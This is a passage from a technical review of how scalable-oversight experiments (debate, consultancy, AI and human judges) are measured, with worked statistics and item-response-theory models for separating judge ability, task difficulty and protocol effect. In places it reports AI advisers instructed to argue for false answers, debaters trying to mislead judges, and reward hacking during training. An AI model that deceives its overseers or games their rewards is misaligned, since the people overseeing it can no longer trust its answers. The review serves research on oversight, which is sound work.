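A judge who examines the answers can do better than OpenTrust only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. If the model is right on a share r of two-choice questions, the condition is (1 − r) × TNR > r × (1 − TPR), where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. When r is 90%, a judge who rejects 10% of the right answers must reject more than 90% of the wrong ones to beat OpenTrust, and when the model is always right, no protocol can beat OpenTrust. OpenTrust beats every protocol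 that falls short of this condition, even though it involves no oversight and would fail completely if the model began to lie.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can meet this standard. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a first guess, chatted with the model and answered again. Half also read arguments for both answers before chatting.

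Accuracy rose from 55% to 69% for people who only chatted and to 73% for those who also read both arguments. Always adopting the model's answer would have scored 75%. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. On questions the model had got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who only chatted, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

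The second study gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

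Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Finding support for any one of the model's claims may have made people trust its conclusion. The research questions did not improve accuracy in these cases.

These results are split by whether the model was wrong, not by whether the judge's first belief was wrong. Recchia and colleagues recommend that future studies test whether more time or computing power helps judges whose first belief is wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* separated judges by their first beliefs, but it compared debate with the judges' earlier answers and with a consultant assigned a side, not with open consultancy.

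A judge can also defer selectively, answering the questions it knows and copying the model on the rest. If the judge knows a share s of the answers and the model has accuracy m on the others, the judge scores s + (1 − s)m. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people knew roughly 43% of the MMLU answers, and the model scored 57.2% when asked directly. If the model was as accurate on the questions people didn't know as it was overall, selective deference would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that people scored when working with the model.

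Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the conversations fits this explanation. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. For the timed reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but people scored 76.8%, so they may have added something there. Selective deference is a poor basis for extrapolation because it works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

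### Scores that depend on the mix of answers

When a judge accepts or rejects proposed answers, its accuracy depends on the share of them that are correct. If that share is π, accuracy is π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR. The AI code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted 91% of correct patches (TPR) and rejected 41% of wrong ones (TNR). The table shows how accurate they would be on different mixes of correct and wrong patches if those two rates stayed the same.

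| Share of patches that are correct | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Accuracy falls by 30 points even though the reviewers are no worse at reviewing. At the top of the range, accuracy also does not distinguish them from a reviewer that accepts everything, which would score 80%.

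Macro-F1 is meant to give such a reviewer a low score. Let TP be the number of correct answers accepted, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for correct answers and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A reviewer that accepts everything has an F1 of zero for wrong answers, so its macro-F1 is 0.44 when 80% of the patches are correct.

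*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 for this reason, since consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with whatever they are shown. Macro-F1 still changes with the mix of correct and incorrect answers, however. It can compare two protocols on the same set of answers, but a drop from one set to another may come from a change in the mix rather than from worse judging.

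The mix can even change during a single experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The share of correct solutions changed during training. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. It is less sensitive to the mix than accuracy is, but it still varies with it.

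Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the classes, because each rate is calculated within one class of answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for evaluating AI judges for this reason. A judge that accepts or rejects everything scores zero.

J still changes with difficulty, because harder questions change the two rates. This change is useful for describing a judge's performance, but gains on easy and hard questions aren't comparable because J, like accuracy, has a ceiling. For example, a protocol that raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on hard questions can't add 20 points on questions where the judge already scores 90%.

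### The share of the gap closed

Researchers sometimes try to solve the ceiling problem by reporting the share of the accuracy gap between judge and expert that a protocol closes. This share is (P − B) / (E − B), where B is the judge's baseline accuracy, P is the judge's accuracy with the protocol, and E is the expert's accuracy.

Measuring the share of the gap between the unaided judge and an expert that a protocol closes removes some of the distortion from easy questions. Suppose a protocol raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on questions the judge can't answer alone, and the expert gets everything right. The protocol closes 40% of the gap, and this share stays the same if we add questions that everyone answers correctly, because the gain and the gap shrink in proportion. But the share also rises when the expert does worse, even if the protocol's gain doesn't change. If the questions the judge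 can't answer become harder for the expert, whose accuracy on them falls to 80%, the same 20-point gain closes 67% of the gap, and if the expert's accuracy falls to 65%, it closes 133%.

The choice of baseline can also change which task the protocol appears to help more on. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, working with the model closed 55% of the gap between people alone and experts on MMLU, and 63% on the reading questions. If the baseline is instead the model alone with its best prompting method, the shares are 40% and 37%, so MMLU has the larger one.

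A small gap also makes the share closed hard to estimate precisely. If B, P and E each have an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of the share closed, R, is approximately (σ / G) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²), where G is the gap E − B. If σ is 2 points and the protocol really closes half the gap, the standard error is about 6 percentage points when the gap is 40 points, but about 49 when the gap is 5. With a gap that small, the estimate could easily be negative or above 100%.

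Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment had a gap of this size. Their model reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% when it trained on the judge's verdicts alone, 74.7% with debate, in which a critic argued against its solutions, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of a gap of less than 5 points. With the other figures unchanged, that share would be 23% if debate's accuracy were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, or 66% if the accuracy from training on true answers were at the bottom of its own interval. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute gain is small and give more weight to their finding that debate kept the judge reliable for longer during training.

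The ratio is therefore least stable on questions so hard that experts barely outperform the judge, and nobody can calculate it for tasks that no expert can do.

### The reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score, the agent score difference, that measures the adviser's incentives rather than the judge's accuracy. It measures how much more reward the adviser would get by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. It requires two separate runs on each question. In one, the adviser argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives that answer. In the other, the adviser argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false one. The score is log p(true) − log p(false).

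For example, suppose the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. These add up to more than 1 because they come from different conversations. The score, using natural logarithms, is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = log(4/3), or about 0.29. If the judge picks the answer it finds more likely, it is right when the adviser is truthful and wrong when the adviser lies, so its accuracy over the two conversations is 50%. The protocol looks worthless when measured by accuracy, but an adviser whose goal is to be believed would still do better by telling the truth.

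By contrast, OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge believes the adviser completely in both runs. The protocol gives the adviser no reason to be honest, however accurate the answers are.

Every question contributes one true and one false argument, so the score doesn't depend on how often advisers are right. The score also allows a comparison with the judge alone, where the adviser's reward is the judge's prior belief in the answer the adviser argues for.

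Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, with plausible wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The only judge was GPT-4o mini. The five advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The score can be infinite when a probability is zero, so they reported a version based on squared errors, which ranges from −2 to 2.

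| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but the size of its advantage depends largely on the baseline. On average it scored 1.06 higher than consultancy but only 0.15 higher than the judge alone. When scores are converted into the average probability the judge gave the correct answer, that probability is about 0.81 for the judge alone and about 0.85 for debates in which both sides speak at once.

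Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy did so badly because questioning the adviser left the judge open to manipulation. But the consultants also had different instructions, under which it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The judge could already solve most of the problems, which left little for any protocol to add. The advisers lied only because they were instructed to, and a model trained to be honest may lie less skillfully than one trained to win. Lying can also work very well on a few questions without changing the average much, so the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases too.

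Gains in the squared-error version also shrink near the ceiling, as gains in accuracy do, because its formula reduces to a difference between probabilities, 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). The logarithmic version avoids this when both debaters speak at once. The judge then reads the same debate whichever side the adviser takes, so p(false) = 1 − p(true) and the score becomes log[p(true) / (1 − p(true))]. This is the log-odds of the correct answer, the scale item response theory uses to measure ability and difficulty.

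## How does item response theory separate task difficulty, judge ability and protocol effect?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from a single table of right and wrong responses. In an oversight experiment, the judge is the test-taker, and a response is right if the verdict matches the ground truth. Ability and difficulty share one scale. Researchers can measure a protocol's effect on the same scale, so they can compare gains on easy and hard questions.

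### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in the 1960s. It gives each judge an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a right verdict is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A judge whose ability equals an item's difficulty is right half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right verdict by e, or about 2.7. One extra logit therefore raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%.

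Rasch's formula separates ability from difficulty because ability cancels out when we compare two items. Suppose a judge of ability θ gets exactly one of two items right, and the items have difficulties b₁ and b₂. The odds that it was item 1 are e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂), which equals e^(b₂ − b₁), so θ drops out. If 100 judges each get exactly one of the two right, and 73 of them are right on item 1, then item 2 is harder by log(73/27), or about one logit, whether the judges are strong or weak. Similarly, difficulty cancels out when we compare two judges who answer the same items, so we can find the difference between their abilities without knowing how hard the items are.

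Some items separate strong judges from weak ones more sharply than others. A second item parameter, the discrimination a, allows for this:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A judge one logit above an item's difficulty is right 88% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. If a is negative, weaker test-takers do better on the item than stronger ones, which often means the answer key is wrong. The tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that negative values picked out faulty questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Experimenters could use the same check on questions that judges keep getting wrong.

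In both formulas, accuracy falls to zero on very hard items, but a judge choosing between two answers can always guess. Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds the guessing floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

With two choices, the guessing parameter c is one half, so a judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right 75% of the time. Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) treats Rasch's model as the special case with no guessing and equal discrimination for all items.

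It is unclear how many of these parameters are worth estimating from language-model data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted all three item response models to responses from 172 language models on 22 datasets. The more complex models predicted no better than Rasch's, probably because there were too few test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gave 192 language models 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. After removing items that could not distinguish between models, 5,067 remained. On all eight benchmarks, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that every item discriminates equally well, and the fitted values of the discrimination parameter *a* varied roughly tenfold.

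Both findings could be right, since discrimination may vary widely but be too hard to estimate for it to improve predictions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how hard it is to estimate. They split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. On two benchmarks, the items' discrimination in the second half was only 28% and 38% of what it had appeared to be in the first. Penalizing extreme values statistically raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

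Oversight experiments usually have far fewer AI judges than this, and human judges each answer few questions, so estimating a separate a for every item is rarely practical. The floor, c, is easier to handle because researchers can set it to one half in a two-choice experiment instead of estimating it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a guessing term seldom improved their fits, but their benchmarks mostly ask for free-form responses.

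### Fitting the model and fixing the scale

Truong and colleagues describe a standard way to fit the model, which starts with provisional difficulties and assumes that abilities follow a bell curve. It averages the probability of each response over that curve, adjusts the difficulties to maximize the probability of the observed responses, and repeats until the estimates settle. Researchers can then hold the difficulties fixed and find the ability that best explains each test-taker's responses. The calculation leaves out missing responses, so test-takers don't all have to answer the same questions.

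The responses determine only differences between θ and b. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every θ and b and halving every a. Researchers must therefore choose an origin and a unit. Truong and colleagues give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 0 is average among the test-takers in that study.

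A difficulty of 2 in one experiment may not equal a difficulty of 2 in another unless the experiments share judges or items that link the two scales. A protocol's effect is a difference between two abilities, so stretching the scale changes the size of the effect, but moving the origin doesn't.

A simulation by Lalor and colleagues shows how large the stretching can be. They created ten test-takers with known abilities from −3.5 to 2.5 and fitted a model to their responses on 1,000 items, some of them invalid. The fitted abilities were in the correct order but ranged from −12.1 to 14.2, more than four times the true range. The stretching was also uneven, with two test-takers whose true abilities differed by 0.06 placed 1.05 apart. A ranking of judges would still be correct under this kind of error, but a protocol effect would be distorted because it is a distance on the scale, and extrapolation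 depends on measuring those distances accurately.

The experimental design must also let the model separate the effects. If judges work alone on easy items and use a protocol only on hard ones, a helpful protocol would produce the same data as a smaller difference in difficulty. The simplest solution is to use the same items with and without the protocol, assigning different judges to each condition if judges would remember the questions.

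### Which items are informative?

An item's information function shows how much a response to it reveals about a judge's ability. Without guessing, the formula is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P).

This is largest when P is one half, because the result is then least predictable. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With a guessing floor, the formula becomes

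I(θ) = a² × [(P − c) / (1 − c)]² × (1 − P) / P.

The table gives the information from one item with a = 1.

| Item difficulty minus judge's ability | No guessing | Two choices (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

With two answer choices, guessing cuts the information from an item at the judge's own level to a third. It does much more damage on hard items, where a right verdict is probably a lucky guess. About 41 items that are three logits too hard give as much information as one item at the judge's level. Items three logits too easy are about 11 times as informative as those three logits too hard. Two-choice experiments are therefore least precise on the items closest to the tasks that oversight is meant for. More answer choices would help by making a correct guess less likely.

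Information functions can also reduce the number of items a test needs. An adaptive test uses them to pick the most informative next item given the responses so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten items chosen this way predicted full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

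### Adding the protocol

Psychometricians have long had to separate more than two influences on a score. When examiners grade essays, a student's mark depends on the student, the essay topic and how strict the examiner is. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) added a term for the judge's severity to Rasch's model. In the resulting many-facet Rasch model, each influence, or facet, adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. In the form given in *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity*, the log-odds of the next higher grade equal the examinee's level minus the sum of the item's difficulty, the judge's severity and the difficulty of that step on the grading scale.

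Explanatory IRT arrives at a similar model by starting from regression. In *Explanatory Response Models*, De Boeck and Wilson (2018) treat responses as outcomes explained by properties of persons, items, or person-item pairs. Their examples of person properties include treatment status. Wilson and De Boeck's earlier *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* compares models that only measure individual differences with models that use such properties to explain them.

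An oversight protocol is a kind of treatment given to the judge. Applying these ideas to oversight means adding its effect, δ, to the judge's ability:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ + δ − b)).

With no protocol, δ is 0. If δ is 1, the protocol makes the judge as accurate as an unaided judge one logit more able. Equivalently, it makes every item one logit easier.

The next table shows this effect for a judge with θ = 0 on two-choice items with a = 1. The last column assumes a perfect expert.

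| Difficulty b | Judge alone | With protocol (δ = 1) | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 1.5 | 62% |
| −1 | 86.6% | 94.0% | 7.5 | 56% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 11.6 | 46% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 75.0% | 11.6 | 32% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 56.0% | 3.6 | 8% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 50.9% | 0.6 | 1% |

The protocol has the same effect in every row, but measured in percentage points it looks negligible on easy items, large on medium ones and small on hard ones. Measured by the share of the gap closed, it seems to get steadily worse as items get harder. Three teams that tested it on items of different difficulty could reach three different conclusions about whether it works.

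Researchers can get a rough value of δ from published accuracies by turning the formula around:

a(θ − b) = log[(P − c) / (1 − P)].

With c at 0.25, the accuracies in Bowman and colleagues' experiment imply that the model's help added 1.0 logit on MMLU and 1.6 logits on the timed reading questions. These figures treat all the questions in a set as equally hard. When difficulties vary, averaging flattens the curve, so the real effects are probably larger. The figures also include the effect of any answers that people copied from the model.

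If δ is constant, a protocol raises the difficulty supervisors can handle by only a fixed amount. Suppose they need 90% accuracy on two-choice items with a = 1. Under the formula, θ + δ − b must then be at least 1.39, so a protocol with a δ of 1 lets them handle items one logit harder than before. On still harder items, accuracy falls toward 50%, as it does without the protocol. To maintain accuracy as tasks get harder indefinitely, the protocol's effect would have to grow with difficulty.

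### Testing whether the effect is constant

Researchers can check for such growth by adding an interaction between protocol and difficulty, for instance by setting δ = δ₀ + k × b. If k is 0, the effect is constant. If k is negative, the protocol helps less as items get harder and eventually does harm. If k is 1, accuracy with the protocol doesn't depend on difficulty. The debate about counting primes comes close to this in theory, because the judge's final check stays easy however large the range.

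The three protocols in the next table have the same effect at b = 0, where δ is 1, but different values of k.

| Difficulty b | Judge alone | Fading effect (k = −0.5) | Constant effect (k = 0) | Growing effect (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94.0% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 51.5% | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.9% | 59.1% |

An experiment confined to items near b = 0 could not tell these protocols apart. Testing k requires items over a wide range of difficulty, and the table shows that a growing effect is much easier to detect than a fading one. At b = 3, the constant and fading effects differ by less than 5 points. If a test finds no significant interaction, the experiment may therefore have had too few hard items.

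If a study uses the same unaided verdicts to estimate task difficulty and as the baseline, regression to the mean can make the protocol's effect seem to grow with difficulty even if it doesn't. Estimating difficulty from separate data avoids this false interaction.

The other error comes from ignoring discrimination. A protocol changes the log-odds by a × δ, the item's discrimination times the protocol effect. If hard items discriminate less, a model that gives every item the same a will therefore show the effect shrinking on hard items even when δ is constant. Lower discrimination also shrinks the differences between strong and weak judges on those items, whereas a real decline in δ does not, so comparing judges can distinguish the two cases.

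The protocol effect can also vary for reasons other than difficulty. Debate may help a lot when a single quotation settles the question and very little when the answer depends on a long calculation, even if unaided judges find the two questions equally hard. Test developers check for a similar problem, called differential item functioning, in which two groups of equal ability perform differently on an item. If the hardest items in an experiment are mostly of one type, researchers could mistake the effect of that type for an effect of difficulty.

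Using one δ for all judges is another strong assumption, and some evidence contradicts it. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 but hurt Gemma 7B on the same text tasks. A single δ can't fit both results, because it shifts every judge's accuracy in the same direction. Fitting them requires a separate δ for each judge, or one that depends on θ. The effect probably depends on the adviser as well, so an estimate made with one adviser may not hold for a stronger one.

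The formula also rules out accuracy below the guessing floor, but judges in real experiments sometimes score below it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, people who began with a false belief scored below 50% both before and after the debate. No value of θ or δ gives such a score when c is 50%. A model of these judges would need to represent how attractive the wrong answer is.

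IRT also assumes that a judge's ability stays the same throughout the test, and that responses are independent given ability and difficulty. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every question, so they may have learned when to trust the model. Answers to questions about the same story are not fully independent, because a judge who misunderstands the story may get them all wrong. Ignoring this dependence makes the estimate of δ look more precise than it is.

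### Separate curves for right and wrong answers

A protocol can change how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, or just how willing the judge is to accept an answer. A simple model separates the two by setting the log-odds of accepting a correct answer to d + λ and the log-odds of rejecting a wrong one to d − λ. Here d measures how well the judge discriminates, and λ measures how much it leans toward accepting.

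If d is 1 and λ is 0, the true positive and true negative rates are both 73%. A protocol that raises λ to 1 without changing d moves them to 88% and 50%. If 80% of the proposed answers are correct, overall accuracy rises from 73% to 80%, and a single fitted curve gives a δ of about +0.4. If only 20% are correct, accuracy falls to 58% and δ is about −0.7. The protocol seems helpful in one experiment and harmful in the other, although its only effect in both is to make the judge more lenient.

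Separate curves for correct and wrong answers, each with its own difficulties, discriminations and protocol effect, would reveal this. Neither curve needs a floor of one half, since a judge who accepts every answer has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%.

The two curves probably have different shapes, because for most of Zhou and colleagues' judges only the true positive rate fell consistently as difficulty rose. Those judges also missed more errors in answers from stronger models. The difficulty of rejecting a wrong answer therefore depends on both the question and the answer, so the difficulty parameter b has to describe the pair.

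The safety benchmarks show a similar trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Averaging the benchmarks into one safety score would therefore hide much of the difference between a model that recognizes harm and one that refuses too readily. A single accuracy curve would similarly hide much of a judge's tendency to accept too readily.

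### The closest applications

The nearest existing counterpart to δ comes from research on coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and access to files. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave each part its own ability, so that an agent's chance of completing a task is

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

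The scaffold's ability plays the same role in this formula as δ. There is no interaction term, so a good scaffold is assumed to help every model equally on every task.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairings of model and scaffold that they had not used to fit it, though they had used each model and each scaffold in other pairings. They scored its predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

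| AUC for new pairings | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on each task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard IRT fitted to all the data | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum of the two abilities predicted outcomes almost as well as a model that had already seen the answers. This is encouraging for an additive protocol effect, but AUC is a weak test of it. Task difficulty explains so much that each task's average success rate alone gives an AUC of about 0.85. The error in predicted ability is more relevant to measuring δ. For 30 new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the ability predicted by adding the two parts was off by 0.79 on average, which is nearly as large as a protocol effect of one logit.

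Ge and colleagues warn that the effects may stop being additive as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds. Debate has a similar problem because developers may train debaters against particular judges. Unlike a scaffold, a debater may also be trying to mislead the judge.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) models differences in leniency between AI judges. Five AI judges graded responses to 820 problems from 53 test configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. The log-odds of a score are modeled as a(θ − b) + γ, where θ is the ability of the model that wrote the response and γ is the judge's leniency. The most lenient judge had a γ of +0.56 and the strictest −0.54, a spread of 1.10 logits, or about a third of the range between the best and worst test-takers. Without a correction, the choice of judge shifted ability estimates by as much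 as 0.36 on average. The correction reduced this to about 0.06.

Patel and colleagues place γ outside the parentheses, so it shifts the log-odds equally on every item. Standard many-facet models with discrimination put it inside, where it has a larger effect on items with high discrimination a. Patel and colleagues argue that a lenient judge reads responses more generously but does not change the difficulty of the problem. By the same reasoning, an oversight protocol that helps a judge understand the question belongs inside the parentheses with θ, while one that only makes the judge more agreeable belongs outside.

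The offsets do not transfer to new judges, so before using a sixth judge, researchers would have to have it grade the problems and estimate its γ. GIM's judges also graded against a reference answer or a rubric, so γ measures how generously they graded, not whether they could recognize a right answer without that help.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) varied the instructions given to seven AI judges by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms. It fitted separate discrimination and difficulty values for each version of the instructions, with the quality of the judged text as the underlying trait. This separates the effect of wording from real differences in quality, much as an oversight model would separate the effect of a protocol. The study then compared the judges with human raters, whose opinions are not ground truth.

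None of these studies jointly estimates judge ability, item difficulty and protocol effect from verdicts in an oversight experiment. This requires recording which judge gave each verdict, on which item and under which protocol. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, with four judges, nine tasks and several protocols, could supply these data. Four judges are too few to show how δ varies with ability, but the many questions they answered could show whether it varies with difficulty.

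## How is difficulty measured for tasks beyond the judge's ability?

In an oversight experiment, an item's difficulty in item response theory (IRT), b, describes how hard the item is to judge. But when a task is beyond the judge's ability, the verdicts are close to guesses and provide little information about b. Researchers then need another measure of difficulty, and the available ones measure different things.

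### Solving, checking and disguise

Difficulty can mean how hard a task is to solve, how hard a given answer is to check, or how easily someone can make a wrong answer look right. These can differ widely, even for a single problem. For example, mathematicians searched for decades for three whole numbers, negative ones allowed, whose cubes add up to 42. They found them only in 2019, after more than a million hours of computing time. Anyone with a computer can check that answer in a second, and the same check would expose any wrong set of numbers. But if someone had claimed in 2018 that no such numbers exist and offered a fifty-page proof, that wrong answer would have been very hard to check, and a skilled writer could have hidden the error anywhere in the proof.

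How hard an answer is to check depends on the answer as well as the question. A wrong answer may be easier or harder to spot depending on who wrote it and who reads it. In Wen and colleagues' study, for instance, further training made a model's wrong programs more convincing without making the problems any harder to solve.

Checking can also take longer than solving. In Pandit and colleagues' study, experts spent over two and a half hours on average grading each solution to a competition problem, which is longer than contestants usually get to solve one.

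Most difficulty scales measure solving, because benchmarks record whether models solve things. The table compares five ways of estimating it.

| Measure | What it requires | If every available judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Many attempts and an answer key | Works only if stronger models sometimes succeed |
| IRT difficulty | A large table of responses from varied models | Works only if stronger models sometimes succeed |
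| Expert solving time | People who can finish the task | Works up to the limit of human ability |
| Rated demands | A rubric and raters who understand the item | Gives a rating that no responses can confirm |
| Prediction from text | Similar items of known difficulty | Gives a prediction that no responses can confirm |

### Pass rates and response tables

An item's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If every attempt fails, the pass rate is zero whether the item is slightly too hard or impossible. Extra attempts help only slowly, since after 300 independent failures the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

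IRT can compare items that different models attempted, but it has the same limit when every model fails an item. Under Rasch's formula, the probability of that result keeps rising as the item's difficulty, b, rises, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A finite estimate requires an added assumption about how difficulties are distributed, such as a bell curve. Even then, two items that the same models all failed get the same estimate, regardless of their content.

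In sandwiching experiments, the judge is weaker than other available models, so experimenters can use the stronger models' responses to rank the difficulty of items that every judge fails. This ranking measures how hard the items are for strong models to solve. Experimenters still have to test whether it predicts how hard the answers are for a weak judge to check.

Existing benchmarks have few items at the top of the difficulty scale. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to 12 language models' responses to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0 on the same scale. Those models included DeepSeek-V3, which newer systems have long overtaken.

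The true gap may be smaller. The formula also included a ceiling for each item, which is the highest chance of success for even a very able model. If all 12 models fail an item, a low ceiling explains the failures just as well as high difficulty. Twelve responses are also very few for estimating an item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

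*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a fine-grained scale, assigned numerical difficulties to problems in six datasets. Three scales used human results from mathematics contests, programming contests and chess puzzles. The other three used the responses of thousands of language models. It was unclear whether the two kinds of scale would agree on the same items.

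In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took existing results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets, covering science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted Rasch's model to each dataset separately to estimate the difficulty of each question, then divided the dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. Newer models not used in the fit also did steadily worse from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the difficulty scale applied to them too.

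The scale had little relation to human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. The highest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length on the MATH dataset and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. An experimenter who sorts items by school grade could therefore find no trend in an AI judge's accuracy, even if accuracy falls steeply as difficulty rises on the models' scale. Sorting items by the models' scale could likewise hide a trend in human judges' accuracy.

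Kordi and colleagues used their bins to test whether training on items of one difficulty improves accuracy on items of other difficulties. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and measured how their accuracy on the other bins changed. Gains were mostly limited to neighboring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range. On the reasoning dataset BBH, training on the hardest items made models worse at easy ones.

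Earlier studies were more optimistic. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues argue that such results may overestimate generalization, because human-based measures label many items "hard" that models find easy, and because splitting difficulty into two or three levels mostly compares adjacent levels.

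The experiment may also have given the models too few examples to learn much from. A tenth of a dataset is only 76 items for the smallest dataset and 117 for the science dataset ARC, where training had almost no effect on any bin.

The study also tested models that answer questions, whereas oversight needs models that evaluate answers. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2024) in which evaluators trained on easy problems generalized to harder ones, although the answering models didn't always. Kordi and colleagues didn't test that result, but their experiment does show that researchers can't assume an effect found at one difficulty will hold several difficulty bins away.

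### Timing experts

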